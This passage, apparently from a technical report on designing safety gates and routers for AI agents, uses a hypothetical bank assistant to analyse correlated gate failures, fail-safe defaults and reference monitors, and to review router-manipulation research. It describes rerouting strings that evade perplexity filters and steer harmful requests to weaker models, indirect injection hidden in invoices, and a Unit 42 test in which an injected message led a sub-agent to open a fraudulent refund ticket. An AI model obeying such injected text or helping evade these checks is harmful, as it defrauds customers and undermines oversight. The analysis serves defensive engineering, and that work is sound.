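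*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) is the study closest to a working agent's safety checks. It tested five gates on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One gate was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges. An action gets past a stack of gates only if every gate misses it.

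| Pair of gates | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Both language models in the table are Claude models. Yang also tested judges from other vendors and found no clear advantage in mixing vendors when comparing only judges with reliable records of which model version had answered.

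To make stacks easier to compare, Yang converts each joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent gates. For two gates that each miss 10.5% of actions, the calculation is:

ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(10.5%)

The pair of Claude models scores about 1.3, compared with 2 for two independent gates, so the second model adds about a third of what an independent gate would.

The result for rules and models is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that they fail independently. Only seven harmful actions got past both gates in the table, and Yang's planned tests of independence were inconclusive. The developers had also tuned or patched the rules using two of the three collections of actions. On the third, the rules missed 53% of the actions that should have been blocked. Such a gate may fail independently of the language model and still let through about half of what the model misses.

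A gate can also become more accurate without improving the stack. When Yang added a pack of rules about cloud computing, the rule gate's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but the gate stopped no additional actions that a group of three judges had missed. The judges had already caught nearly everything that the new rules caught.

It is unclear why the language models failed together. Hard cases explained 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty. The rest could reflect shared training, or kinds of difficulty that Yang's measures didn't capture.

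As with the bank's human-handoff lane, the results depend on whether handing an action to a person counts as stopping it. One judge handed over 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those count as stopped and 9.8% if they don't, and changing how they were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions. Yang did not test an attacker who adapts to the gates, so the figures describe ordinary harmful actions, not deliberate attempts to get past both gates at once.

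### Several judgements from one model

The studies so far compare systems that do the same job, but a coupled component makes two different judgements about one request. Research on automated grading gives some idea of how one judgement can affect another.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-4 scored a text for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single answer. The earlier scores biased the later ones, and the later ones matched experts' ratings less well. What a language model has already written affects what it writes next, so the same could happen with the bank's two fields. After writing "lane: information", the model may be more likely to write "may proceed: yes". GPT-4 is an old model, so the effect may be larger or smaller in newer models.

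People make linked errors too. In what psychologists call the halo effect, a rater's impression of one quality affects their scores for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that a model's errors on different traits of an essay had an average correlation of 0.26. On two sets of essays that people had also marked, none of the models showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters, so replacing the model with a person would not reliably remove the problem. Asking for each judgement separately is a more direct remedy, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main tests, citing research on halo effects.

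### Several kinds of threat in one guard model

Combining jobs can also make a model worse at each of them. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, argue that this problem, which they call task interference, occurs when a single guard model has to recognize many kinds of threat. For example, an agent that deletes emails without permission breaks a rule about agents, but the text may contain nothing that looks harmful.

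The researchers built GuardZoo for their study, a collection of 32,460 conversations with labels for 15 kinds of harm. Three language models from different companies labelled every conversation. The researchers accepted the label if all three agreed, which happened for 62% of conversations, and sent the rest to human annotators. Given how often models share errors, some of the agreed labels are probably wrong, and guard models that make the same mistakes would be scored as correct.

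Their alternative to a single guard model is RouteGuard, in which a router reads the conversation and picks one or more of five small expert models. Each expert checks for only one group of harms, and the system combines their findings. The table compares the experts with single models of the same size trained on all 15 categories. It gives F1 scores out of 100, which penalize both missed harms and false alarms, and model sizes in billions of parameters (weights).

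| Group of harms | Expert (0.6B) | Single model (0.6B) | Expert (8B) | Single model (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4 | 80.6 | 93.6 | 83.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.7 | 80.6 | 83.7 | 81.4 |
| Physical harm | 78.6 | 73.1 | 80.3 | 78.3 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 | 82.6 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| Social risks | 70.7 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 74.2 |

The experts did much better on agent safety, which suggests that learning the other categories made a single model worse at it. But the larger single model beat the larger expert on social risks, which include hate speech and misinformation, and the small single model was slightly better on non-violent misconduct. Learning several tasks together therefore seems to help with some other kinds of harm.

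The complete system's advantage is much smaller than the agent-safety scores suggest. On conversations from the same sources as the training data, the largest RouteGuard averaged 71.0 across categories for identifying the kind of harm, and the best single model averaged 70.5. On the simpler question of whether a conversation was safe, both were right about 89% of the time. With the smallest router, RouteGuard answered that question less accurately than a single model of the same size (86.3% against 87.4%). RouteGuard's advantage was larger on conversations from unfamiliar sources, where its largest version was right 87.1% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the best single model tested.

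RouteGuard also performed better when the researchers introduced new kinds of threat one at a time. The single models lost some of their ability to identify harms as they trained on each new kind. For RouteGuard, the researchers left the existing experts unchanged, added a new one and retrained the router. But they retrained the router on a sample from every kind of threat, old and new, so some of the advantage may come from the data rather than the design.

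This remedy puts a router in front of the safety check. If RouteGuard's router classifies a conversation as safe, no expert checks it. If the router sends a cyberattack only to the expert on social risks, that expert is trained to report nothing, because the attack is outside its group. Either routing error can cause a false pass, however good the cybersecurity expert is. Mo and colleagues don't report the router's error rate separately, so it is unclear how many of the system's false passes are due to routing errors.

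The case for sharing is strongest where one task supplies information the other needs, as when Ferrao and colleagues' models judged harm better after describing the user's aim. RouteGuard's tasks are all kinds of harm detection, so its results don't show whether also learning to choose lanes would make a model better or worse at detecting harm, or harder for an attacker to fool.

### The missing measurement

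None of these studies measures how often one agent component makes both a gate error and a misroute on the same request. Yang's gates only decide whether an action may proceed, not where it goes. The multiple-choice studies compare different models' answers to the same question, whereas a coupled component uses one model to answer two questions.

The test by Cao and colleagues described at the start gives a rough upper limit on joint failures. Without the rules, the model picked the wrong service in about 12 of 200 cases and made 96 false passes. Even if all the wrong choices were among those 96 cases, the model chose the right service in about 84 of them, so most of its gate errors were not joint failures. This is weak evidence about a real coupled component, which would have the rules. Such a component might make far fewer gate errors, and a larger share of them might come from misread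 requests.

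## Is a combined component a single point of failure?

Whether a combined component is a single point of failure for safety depends mostly on what comes after it. If its answer directly triggers a payment, one fault can lose a customer's money. If the payment tool runs its own check, the loss takes two faults, or one fault that affects both the component and the check. The component is a single point of failure for service either way, because every request passes through it and all four of the bank's lanes stop when it stops.

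### A fault tree for the bank's assistant

Engineers set out this kind of argument as a fault tree, which starts from a harmful outcome and works back to the faults that could cause it. Any one of the branches joined by OR is enough to cause the outcome, while branches joined by AND must occur together. Suppose the outcome is that the assistant sends money on a request it should have stopped. Without a later check, the tree has four branches:

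- The assistant sends the money if any of these happens (OR):
  - the coupled component misjudges the request;
  - the component crashes, times out or returns malformed output, and the software lets the request through;
  - the request reaches a lane that can move money without meeting the gate;
  - an edit meant to improve routing has changed which requests the component allows.

An independent check at the payment tool changes the tree:

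- The assistant sends the money if either of these happens (OR):
  - the coupled component fails in any of the four ways, and the payment check also fails (AND);
  - a shared cause defeats both at once.

Any of the four faults can cause the failure on its own in the first tree, but only the shared cause can in the second. If 1% of harmful requests get past the component, and the check independently misses 1% of those, the assistant sends money on one harmful request in 10,000.

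Splitting the component into a gate and a router still leaves the gate as a single point of failure. If the gate wrongly passes a scam payment, a working router will still send it to the payments lane. Separation stops routing faults from disabling the gate, but catching the gate's own mistakes requires a second check.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

When the component labels "Move my savings into the safe account the caller just gave me" as "payments" and misses the likely scam, a later check helps only if it covers something the component missed. Confirming the customer's identity wouldn't help, because the real customer is asking, but a rule that pauses large transfers to a payee added the same day might.

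If the component crashes or times out, the software falls back on a default. That default should usually send the customer somewhere if a router gives no answer, but stop the request if a safety gate gives no answer. A combined component has to use one default for both, and in *chATLAS* that default is to fail open.

A small detail in the code can make a system fail open when output is malformed. Suppose the bank's software blocks a request only when the permission field contains "no". An empty or misspelled field then lets the request through. If the software instead proceeds only when the field contains "yes", the same faults stop the request.

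In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the second approach, which they called fail-safe defaults. They pointed out that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block legitimate access, which people quickly notice, while a mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The bank's customers will complain within minutes if payments stop, but few will complain if the gate stops blocking anything.

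Failing closed can also cause harm. If a crash stops every lane, a customer can't report a stolen card. The bank can reduce this problem by choosing a separate default for each lane, so that payments stop, the help pages stay available and urgent messages go to staff.

### Gates that a misroute skips

Suppose the bank puts its fraud check inside the payments lane, and later adds a savings lane that can schedule transfers. The router sends "Put £4,000 in the pot my new adviser set up" to the savings lane, so the fraud check never runs and the money leaves. RouteBR has a milder version of this weakness, since the choice of service determines which identity requirements apply.

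Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described a general defence called a reference monitor. It compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does this:

- It must be tamper-proof, because otherwise an attacker can disable it.
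- It must always run. If designers suspend it for some programs, those programs become part of the security system and have to meet the other two requirements.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

If the bank's router decides whether the fraud check runs, the router is part of the security system. A large language model can't meet the third requirement because nobody can test its response to every possible message. Anderson made a similar objection to GCOS III, an operating system of the time that suspended its memory checks while running its own code on a user's behalf. With its supporting software, it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely.

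The bank can avoid skipped checks by putting the fraud check in front of the payment tool, so that every lane goes through it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this complete mediation. They also advised being sceptical about reusing an earlier check's result to save time. If the bank approves a payment at the start of a conversation and the customer then changes the payee, the check has to run again. Developers can also leave out a check by never turning it on, as with the optional safety prompt for agents in Amazon Bedrock.

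### Routing edits that change what is allowed

Suppose customers complain that the assistant answers payment requests with help articles. A developer adds a line to the coupled component's prompt, telling it to choose payments whenever a message mentions moving money to an account. Routing accuracy rises in the next test. But the scam victim's message also mentions moving money to an account, so the component now labels it "payments" instead of handing it to a member of staff. Nobody intended to change the safety policy, and a test of ordinary routing wouldn't reveal the change.

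This kind of fault can do more damage than a single misjudgement because it affects every similar message until someone notices. A new version of the underlying model can introduce the same kind of fault even if the prompt hasn't changed.

Industrial plants have a comparable problem. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide for companies that buy and run industrial safety systems, notes that control systems generally change far more often than safety systems. Keeping the two apart lets engineers adjust the controls without reopening the safety design. *Separating process control and safety systems*, from the trade magazine Control Engineering, warns that programmers are more likely to change a safety protection by accident when the systems are integrated.

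A bank that keeps the coupled component should rerun its safety tests after every routing edit. Each rerun would take about 4,600 harmful test requests at the confidence level used earlier. Software can run these tests automatically, so the expense may be acceptable, but the team has to remember to treat every routing edit as a safety edit. With a separate gate, the team can change the router without retesting the gate, unless the gate uses the router's answer.

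### Why reactors and chemical plants separate the two jobs

A nuclear reactor has a control system that keeps it running normally and a protection system that acts when conditions become dangerous. The bank's router is like the control system and its gate like the protection system. CustomsMobile's *Appendix A to Part 50—General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* reproduces the US rules for designing both reactor systems. The rules originated in the Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, an amendment to the commission's licensing regulations.

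Criterion 24, on separating protection from control, allows the two systems to share components within limits. If any single control component or shared component fails, what remains must still meet every reliability, redundancy and independence requirement for a protection system. One of these, in Criterion 21, is that no single failure may disable protection. The rules also count several failures with one cause as a single failure, so a gate error and a misroute caused by one misreading would count as one failure.

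The bank's coupled component would fail this test if nothing came after it, because its failure would leave no protection. Adding one payment check wouldn't be enough, since that check would then be a single point of failure. To meet the reactor standard, the bank would need two independent payment checks as well as the coupled component.

That is more than many assistants need, and regulators don't apply the same standard to every reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says in its guidance on research reactors and other non-power facilities that most can pose an acceptably small risk without separating the protection system from other subsystems. An exception could be justified on similar grounds for an assistant that only answers questions from the bank's help pages. The rules for power reactors may change too. Hale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*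 that the NRC proposed a broad rewrite in September 2026 that would give more weight to the level of risk.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets comparable rules for chemical plants and other process industries in its standard 61511-1. The edition before the 2016 revision (IEC, 2003) requires an ordinary control system to be separate enough that it can't compromise the safety system. Designers may use one device for both jobs, but if its failure would create a need for the safety function, they must first show that the overall risk is acceptable. The stated reason is that such a failure creates an emergency at once, and the safety system may be unable to respond. A coupled component has the same weakness, because when it misreads the scam victim's message, it proposes a harmful payment and also disables the gate that should have stopped that payment.

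If a safety system also does other work, any of its hardware or software that could impair a safety function must meet the standard for the most demanding safety function. For the bank, the routing prompt, the list of lanes and the software that summarizes conversations would then come under safety review.

The IEC also limits the risk reduction a plant can credit to an ordinary control system to a factor of less than ten. If the bank treated its coupled component this way, it would assume that more than one in ten harmful requests got past the component, however well the component did in tests. For no more than one in 10,000 to get through overall, the later checks would have to miss fewer than one in 1,000 of those that reached them.

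The IEC also requires a manual way to trigger the safety equipment without relying on the safety system's own logic, unless the safety specification says otherwise. The bank could provide a "freeze my card" button that doesn't use the model. For one class of general-purpose controller, the 2003 edition requires an assessment to show that the system doesn't use artificial intelligence.

Engineers sometimes combine control and safety. Control Engineering lists easier simulation, common spare parts and less training among the benefits, which are similar to a software team's reasons for merging a gate and a router. The 61508 Association accepts that running both in the same controller may have advantages, but warns that it may take significant extra technical and organizational work. Such designs were still uncommon in 2017.

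### Two keys and a confused compiler

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege is the most direct security argument against a single point of failure. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. In the bank's assistant, the model's proposal could be one key and a payee rule in ordinary code could be the other. In a coupled component, the "payments" label serves as both keys, so one wrong label can open the lock.

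Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism is to keep the design as small and simple as possible, so that people can inspect the protection mechanism line by line. People can inspect a short payee rule this way but not a language model, whether or not the model also routes requests, so using one component instead of two isn't enough to satisfy the principle. Saltzer and Schroeder describe all their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

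Separating the permission from the choice of action doesn't always solve the problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the system let it overwrite the billing data.

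The compiler acted on both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to specify which it was using. A bank's account-analysis lane could have the same fault if it can read every customer's records. Suppose a customer enters a neighbour's account number and asks for the balance. The router correctly chooses account analysis, the gate may classify the request as an ordinary question, and the lane uses the bank's authority to answer it.

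Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorizes the compiler to write to it. The "payments" label also combines a choice with a permission, but the model creates the label from the customer's words, whereas a capability has to come from someone who already has the authority. At login, the bank's software could issue capabilities for the customer's own accounts. The model could choose among these but couldn't create one for the neighbour's account, however badly it misread the message. This wouldn't protect the scam victim, who is authorized to move the savings.

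### Putting a number on shared causes

Reliability engineers often estimate the effect of a shared cause with the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the fraction of each check's misses that come from a cause that defeats both checks. If each check misses a fraction p of harmful requests, then:

P(both miss) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers independent misses that happen to coincide. Suppose each check misses 1% and a shared cause accounts for 10% of those misses:

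0.1 × 1% + (0.9 × 1%)² ≈ 0.11%

Out of a million harmful requests, about 1,080 get past both checks, which is about 11 times the 100 (0.01%) expected if the checks were independent. The shared cause accounts for 1,000 of them.

A third check with the same weakness would therefore barely help, because the joint miss rate would still be about 0.1%. Halving beta to 5% would reduce the rate for two checks from 0.11% to about 0.06%. Even at a beta of 10%, though, the second check stops almost nine in ten of the harmful requests that get past the first.

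Beta can be much higher for language models. The joint misses of the two Claude models in Yang's tests imply a beta of about 47%. A beta of zero is a better fit for Yang's pairing of rules with a language model, though that estimate is based on very few joint misses.

The model is a rough summary that assumes both checks miss equally often and the shared cause always defeats both, and it doesn't identify the cause. Even in nuclear engineering, finding such causes in software is difficult. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the task of showing that digital safety systems have no common-cause failures is still under discussion. In a draft report, the NRC (2014) warned that unwanted interactions and side effects were becoming significant sources of hazard in digital systems. The reactor criteria on CustomsMobile, current to August 2026, still list systematic failures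 that disable several redundant parts together as a matter that needs further development. A bank has to estimate beta from tests of its own checks rather than adopt the 10% in the example.

### When a second check is worth having

Two checks in series stop more legitimate payments than one. If each wrongly blocks 2% of them independently, together they block almost 4%. If each is unavailable 0.1% of the time (about 43 minutes a month) and both fail closed, payments could be unavailable for about twice as long.

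These costs can outweigh the benefit when harmful requests are rare. Suppose the bank receives 100,000 payment requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the checks have the miss rates from the beta-factor example. The second check prevents about 0.9 harmful payments and wrongly blocks about 1,960 legitimate ones, or roughly 2,200 false blocks for each harmful payment prevented. If a false block costs the bank £2 in staff time and annoyance, the second check pays for itself only if the average harmful payment causes a loss of more than about £4,400.

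If a more precise second check wrongly blocks only 0.1% of legitimate payments, there are about 110 false blocks for each harmful payment prevented, and the average loss needs to exceed only about £220 to justify the check. The bank can also ask the customer to confirm a suspicious payment instead of refusing it, and leave the check out of lanes that can't move money. Safety engineers also plan for false alarms, and the IEC requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of unnecessary shutdowns before they build the system.

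A second check adds little if it misses the same things as the first, as the high beta for the two Claude models shows. As a partial remedy, nuclear plants often back up the main protection system with a different one, in case a common-cause failure disables the first, according to the IAEA. Criterion 22 likewise requires designers to use diversity in function or design as far as practical. For the bank, a payee rule that reads account records would be a better backup than a second model, provided it covers the right danger.

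Attackers are a more serious problem for the comparison with hardware, because they don't choose requests at random. If an attacker sends 1,000 varied messages and each has a 0.11% chance of passing both checks, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%. With fully independent checks, it would still be about 10%. A skilled attacker would do better by learning from each refusal, and could reuse a message that worked. Anderson complained that computer controls of the period could contain accidents but not malicious users, because their designers had assumed a benign environment. Saltzer and Schroeder add that nobody can reliably estimate how long an attacker will take to find an error in a protection mechanism.

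The miss rates therefore can't predict how well the bank's checks will resist deliberate manipulation. But the argument for a second check doesn't depend on those rates if the check uses information the attacker can't change. A cleverly worded message may cause the coupled component to choose payments, but it can't change the date the customer added the payee.

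## What can an attacker gain by manipulating the router?

An attacker who can influence a router can choose which part of the system handles a message. Depending on the system, that could be a more expensive model, a less protected model, or a tool that moves money. Most experiments so far have been about routing to expensive models. They still matter for safety, because if one component decides both safety and routing, and "refuse" is one of its labels, steering a harmful message to any other label also bypasses the safety check.

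### Control-plane integrity

*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea of control-plane integrity. The term "control plane" comes from computer networking, and here it means the software that decides which language models to call and what text to send them. A control plane has integrity if users can't subvert those decisions through how they write their queries.

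To make this precise, the researchers record each call as a pair, consisting of the model and the text it received. The designer's policy is a condition that a sequence of these pairs must meet. For a system with a cheap model and an expensive one, the policy might be:

queries sent to the expensive model ÷ all queries ≤ ε

Here ε is the share of queries for which the designer is willing to pay the higher price. An attack succeeds if it produces queries that violate the policy. In a harder version, the attacker starts with a fixed set of queries and must alter them without making the answers worse.

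The policy doesn't have to be about cost. The bank's might be that no likely scam payment ever reaches the payments lane.

Manipulating the router differs from a jailbreak, which tries to make a model write something it would normally refuse to. But Shafran and colleagues point out that manipulating the router could help with a jailbreak. If a system detects harmful content by sending it to specialist models, an attacker could try to steer a message away from the specialist that would recognize it. The researchers left this attack to future work. RouteGuard, the set of small expert models described earlier, also relies on routing content to specialists.

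The router itself can also be malicious. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes a study of 428 commercial and free routing services, nine of which inserted malicious code into tool calls. *VeriRouter* (2026) offers cryptographic proofs that a router chose an eligible model, but these wouldn't stop a user from writing a message that leads an uncompromised router to make the wrong choice.

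### Steering queries to the expensive model

Shafran and colleagues tested four open-source routers, each of which scores how much a query needs the stronger of two models:

- a similarity router, which compares the query with past ones;
- a matrix-factorization router, which uses learned numerical profiles of queries and models;
- a small classifier based on the language model BERT;
- a larger language model trained to rate difficulty.

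The researchers set each router's threshold so that it sent about half of ordinary queries to the strong model. They then used an automated search to find short text strings that raised a router's score, and added the same string to every query.

When the attacker knew everything about the router, the strings redirected an average of 94% of the queries that would otherwise have gone to the weak model. When the researchers developed the strings on one router and used them on another, the average was 70%, although it was only 16% for one pair of routers on one set of questions. An attacker therefore doesn't need access to the target router if they can develop the strings on a similar one.

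The added text rarely harmed the answers. On school maths problems, where the strong model was much better, the system's score rose from 44–50% to 63–67%. Scores changed little on general knowledge and open-ended questions, where the two models were about equally good. A user who pays a low flat rate could therefore get the expensive model's answers at the application owner's expense.

The same strings had mixed effects on three commercial routers in late 2024. On Unify, they redirected 79% to 91% of weak-model queries, multiplying the total cost by 1.7. On NotDiamond, they redirected only 15% to 21%, but that router already sent 82% of ordinary queries to the strong model. On OpenRouter, nine of the 40 strings sent every query to a more expensive model, at more than eight times the original cost, and the rest had no effect. These services may have changed since.

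*Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026), an overview of open problems in agent security, cites a newer attack called Route to Rome that also raises costs by steering routers to expensive models.

### Filters and detectors

Many of the strings look like gibberish, so Shafran and colleagues tried filtering queries by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. In one test the filter caught 97% of the altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones. The researchers then searched for low-perplexity strings, and in the same test the filter caught none of them. The new strings were often less effective, but they still redirected at least half of the weak-model queries in every test.

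The researchers considered other defences but did not test them. A second language model could check whether a query looks natural, or rewrite it before it reaches the router, but either would add a model call to every query and so cancel much of the saving from routing.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, built a faster defence, which is unrelated to RouteGuard. It is a small detector in front of the router that compares each new query with four ordinary ones and blocks the new query if most of the comparisons suggest tampering. The researchers tested it on the same four open-source routers. On simple questions with added rerouting text, it cut the attacks' success rate from 86–100% to zero and took 0.009 seconds per query.

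The detector also blocks some legitimate queries. Zhang and colleagues report an average false-positive rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. In a separate test, the detector correctly classified 96% of genuinely complex questions, which are the ones most easily mistaken for altered queries. At the bank, a 4% error rate would mean blocking one in 25 difficult but legitimate questions.

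General-purpose guard models did badly at detecting the altered queries. Llama Guard was about as accurate as random guessing, and Prompt Guard flagged nearly every ordinary query. Llama Guard's result isn't very surprising, because it checks for harmful content and the altered queries were ordinary questions with some odd text in front. So a bank can't assume its existing gate will detect a message written to steer the router.

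Zhang and colleagues also tried a majority vote among the four routers, but the attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time. All four routers were trained on the same human preference data, so this looks like another common-cause failure.

### Steering harmful requests to the less protected model

Zhang and colleagues also measured how rerouting affects safety. They asked 50 harmful questions directly and in four jailbreak versions each, making 250 prompts. The strong model, GPT-4o, gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts, and the weak model, Mixtral, to 76%. The table gives the results for the most effective attack on each router.

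| Router | Harmful answers before attack | Harmful answers after attack | Prompts sent to the weak model after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 43% | 73% | 96% |
| Similarity | 45% | 59% | 73% |
| BERT classifier | 45% | 52% | 61% |
| Language model | 40% | 51% | 67% |

The change in routing explains nearly all of the extra harm. If a share w of the prompts goes to the weak model, the expected rate of harmful answers is:

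w × 76% + (1 − w) × 10.4%

For the matrix-factorization router, the attack raised w from 50% to 96.2%. The formula gives rates of 43.2% before the attack and 73.5% after it, and the actual rates were 42.8% and 73.4%. The attack changed which model answered without making either model less safe.

The attacker's gain therefore depends on the difference between the models' rates of harmful answers. If both had given harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts, rerouting would have achieved nothing. A developer can measure this difference before deployment, and closing it defends against rerouting without having to detect the attack. The same applies to a provider that hands flagged requests to a weaker model.

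The formula also shows how much harm the router did without an attacker. Sending every prompt to GPT-4o would have produced harmful answers 10.4% of the time, and ordinary routing roughly quadrupled that rate. The researchers set the thresholds to send half of the prompts to each model, so a real system might do better or worse. Kassem et al. (2026) found in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* that a BERT-based router sent jailbreak attempts to weaker models while sending all coding and maths questions to the most powerful one. A router that judges only difficulty can send a dangerous question to the less protected model because the question is short and simple.

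GPT-4o and Mixtral are old models, and the gap may be smaller in current systems. The researchers also used a classifier that judged whether each answer was harmful but didn't measure how useful it would be to a criminal. A weaker model may refuse fewer harmful requests but give less useful answers. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the security company Adversa AI that a short phrase could make GPT-5's router send a harmful request to a less secure model, but they didn't test GPT-5 themselves.

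Steering queries down to the weak model is generally harder than steering them up to the strong one. With full knowledge of the routers, Shafran and colleagues redirected 67% to 78% of strong-model queries on the matrix-factorization router, but no more than 5% on the language-model router. Some strings meant to lower that router's score raised it instead. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding text, especially odd text, tends to make a query look more complex. Reaching a less protected model is therefore harder than the very high success rates for cost attacks imply.

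Choosing a different type of router isn't a dependable defence either. Lotfi and colleagues cite research in which similarity routers resisted attack better than trained neural ones. But in Shafran and colleagues' tests, an attacker with full knowledge of the similarity router redirected at least 90% of the queries it would have sent to the weak model.

Lotfi and colleagues describe downgrading to a less aligned model as a way to get around safety checks, but they ran no experiments. They cite Shafran and colleagues, among others, who show that downgrading can work but don't measure whether the answers become more harmful. Zhang and colleagues' results are better evidence, though Lotfi and colleagues discuss that kind of work on detectors only as a defence. They also write that such detectors haven't been tested against attackers who adapt to them, but RerouteGuard has.

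### Steering requests to a chosen tool

For an agent like the bank's, an attacker who can choose the tool is the more serious worry, because a message that reaches the payments lane can start a transfer. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that a compromised router could steer requests towards models with exploitable tools, but they say that the effect of routing on later tool use is largely unexplored.

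The attacker could also be a third party. Customers have little to gain from tricking the bank into spending their own money, but a fraudster could hide instructions in an invoice that a customer asks the assistant to explain. If the router reads the invoice together with the question, the fraudster's text can influence which lane it chooses. Shafran and colleagues mention similar indirect attacks as future work.

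The closest practical test is in *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, by Unit 42, a security team at Palo Alto Networks. The team attacked a sample application for managing energy use, which AWS publishes for teaching, running on Amazon Bedrock. It has a supervisor agent and three sub-agents that forecast consumption, advise on solar panels and reduce peak demand. The team tested it with the supervisor handling every request, and then with a router that passes simple requests straight to a sub-agent.

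The attacker in the test was an ordinary user who could only type into the chatbot. The application used AWS's default prompts, and Bedrock's optional safeguards were off, including the pre-processing check described earlier.

The team identified the application's sub-agents and delivered messages to the ones it chose, both with and without the router. Some sub-agents then described their instructions and tools. In the most serious case, which didn't involve the router, the supervisor passed a message to the solar-panel agent, which opened a fraudulent support ticket for a refund and account credits. That agent was supposed to open tickets only for solar-panel problems it couldn't resolve automatically. The tool's log shows that the tool received exactly the text the attacker supplied.

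Unit 42 then switched on Bedrock's guardrail against prompt attacks, a filter that works separately from the agents' prompts. The guardrail stopped all the attacks. Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself, and Amazon's security team confirmed that the pre-processing check and the guardrail block these attacks when developers configure them properly.

This is good evidence that a chatbot user can reach a chosen tool when nothing checks the message first. It's weaker evidence about how well the guardrail works, because Unit 42 doesn't report redesigning its attacks to get past it. Shafran and colleagues' perplexity filter also looked effective until the attacker adapted. Unit 42 gives no success rates and covers one sample application with one underlying model.

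In the test, choosing the sub-agent was only part of the attack. The solar-panel agent was the right one for opening tickets, and the damage came from what the attacker got it to write in one. Unit 42 recommends giving each agent only the tools it needs and having those tools check their inputs. At the bank, a payment tool that rejects unknown payees would limit the loss even if an attacker always reached the payments lane.

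Plain instructions worked much better against Bedrock than in the tests of model routers, where Shafran and colleagues found that telling a router to treat a query as complex usually failed. Those routers produce a score, whereas Bedrock's supervisor and router are language models that follow instructions. A coupled component built from a general-purpose language model is more like Bedrock's, so an attacker may be able to manipulate it with ordinary sentences, without an automated search.

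### One decision to manipulate, or two

To misuse the bank's payments lane through a coupled component with a single list of labels, an attacker needs one result, the label "payments". With a separate gate and router, the same message has to get "allow" from the gate and "payments" from the router. The chance of success is:

P(gate allows) × P(router picks payments, given that the gate allows)

If safety and routing are decided separately, an attacker's message must both pass the safety check and be routed to payments. If each has a 10% probability and the two are independent, the message succeeds 1% of the time. If a single component makes both decisions and labels 10% of the attacker's messages "payments", 10% succeed. In this example, separating the decisions makes each message one-tenth as likely to succeed.

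Zhang and colleagues' test of adaptive attacks gives some idea of how much a second requirement hinders an attacker. They searched for text that would both redirect a query and get past a detector, RerouteGuard. An attacker who could see the router's and detector's scores, but not their inner workings, succeeded 94% of the time on average without the detector and never with it. For an attacker who also knew the inner workings, adding the detector reduced the success rate from 94% to 29%.

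A separate safety gate might not do as well. Zhang and colleagues trained RerouteGuard to recognize the kind of text these attacks use, so changes that helped the text fool the router tended to make it easier to detect. They also tested this on attempts to reach the expensive model, not on harmful requests. Although one search method found no text that fooled both the router and the detector, the better-informed attacker found some. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Shafran and colleagues compared a coupled component with separate ones under the same attack.

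The second requirement adds almost nothing when a request already belongs in the lane the attacker wants. If a scam victim asks to move savings to a "safe account", a router that works perfectly will choose the payments lane. The second probability in the formula is then close to 100%, and the fraudster only has to get the message past the gate. Separation helps more with the invoice, because the customer's question belongs in the information lane. The hidden text has to pass the gate as harmless and also make the router treat it as a payment request, and wording that achieves one may prevent the other.

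Separation also adds little protection if the same text can manipulate both components. This is likely if the bank calls one model twice, because an instruction that the model obeys in one call may well work in the other. Separate models may not be much better. Shafran and colleagues' strings often worked on routers they weren't designed for, and Zhang and colleagues' majority vote failed for the same reason. But those routers all did the same job, and text that manipulates a router may work less well on a gate.

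An attacker can also work on the two decisions one at a time if the assistant's replies show which one stopped the attack. Suppose one message in 100 gets past the gate, one in 100 reaches the payments lane, and the two are independent. An attacker who learns only whether an attempt succeeded needs about 10,000 tries on average. But suppose the assistant replies "I can't help with that" when the gate blocks a message, and sends a help article when the router chooses the information lane. The attacker can then find wording that gets past the gate in about 100 tries and wording that reaches the payments lane in another 100. If the two pieces of wording still work when combined, the attack takes about 200 tries.

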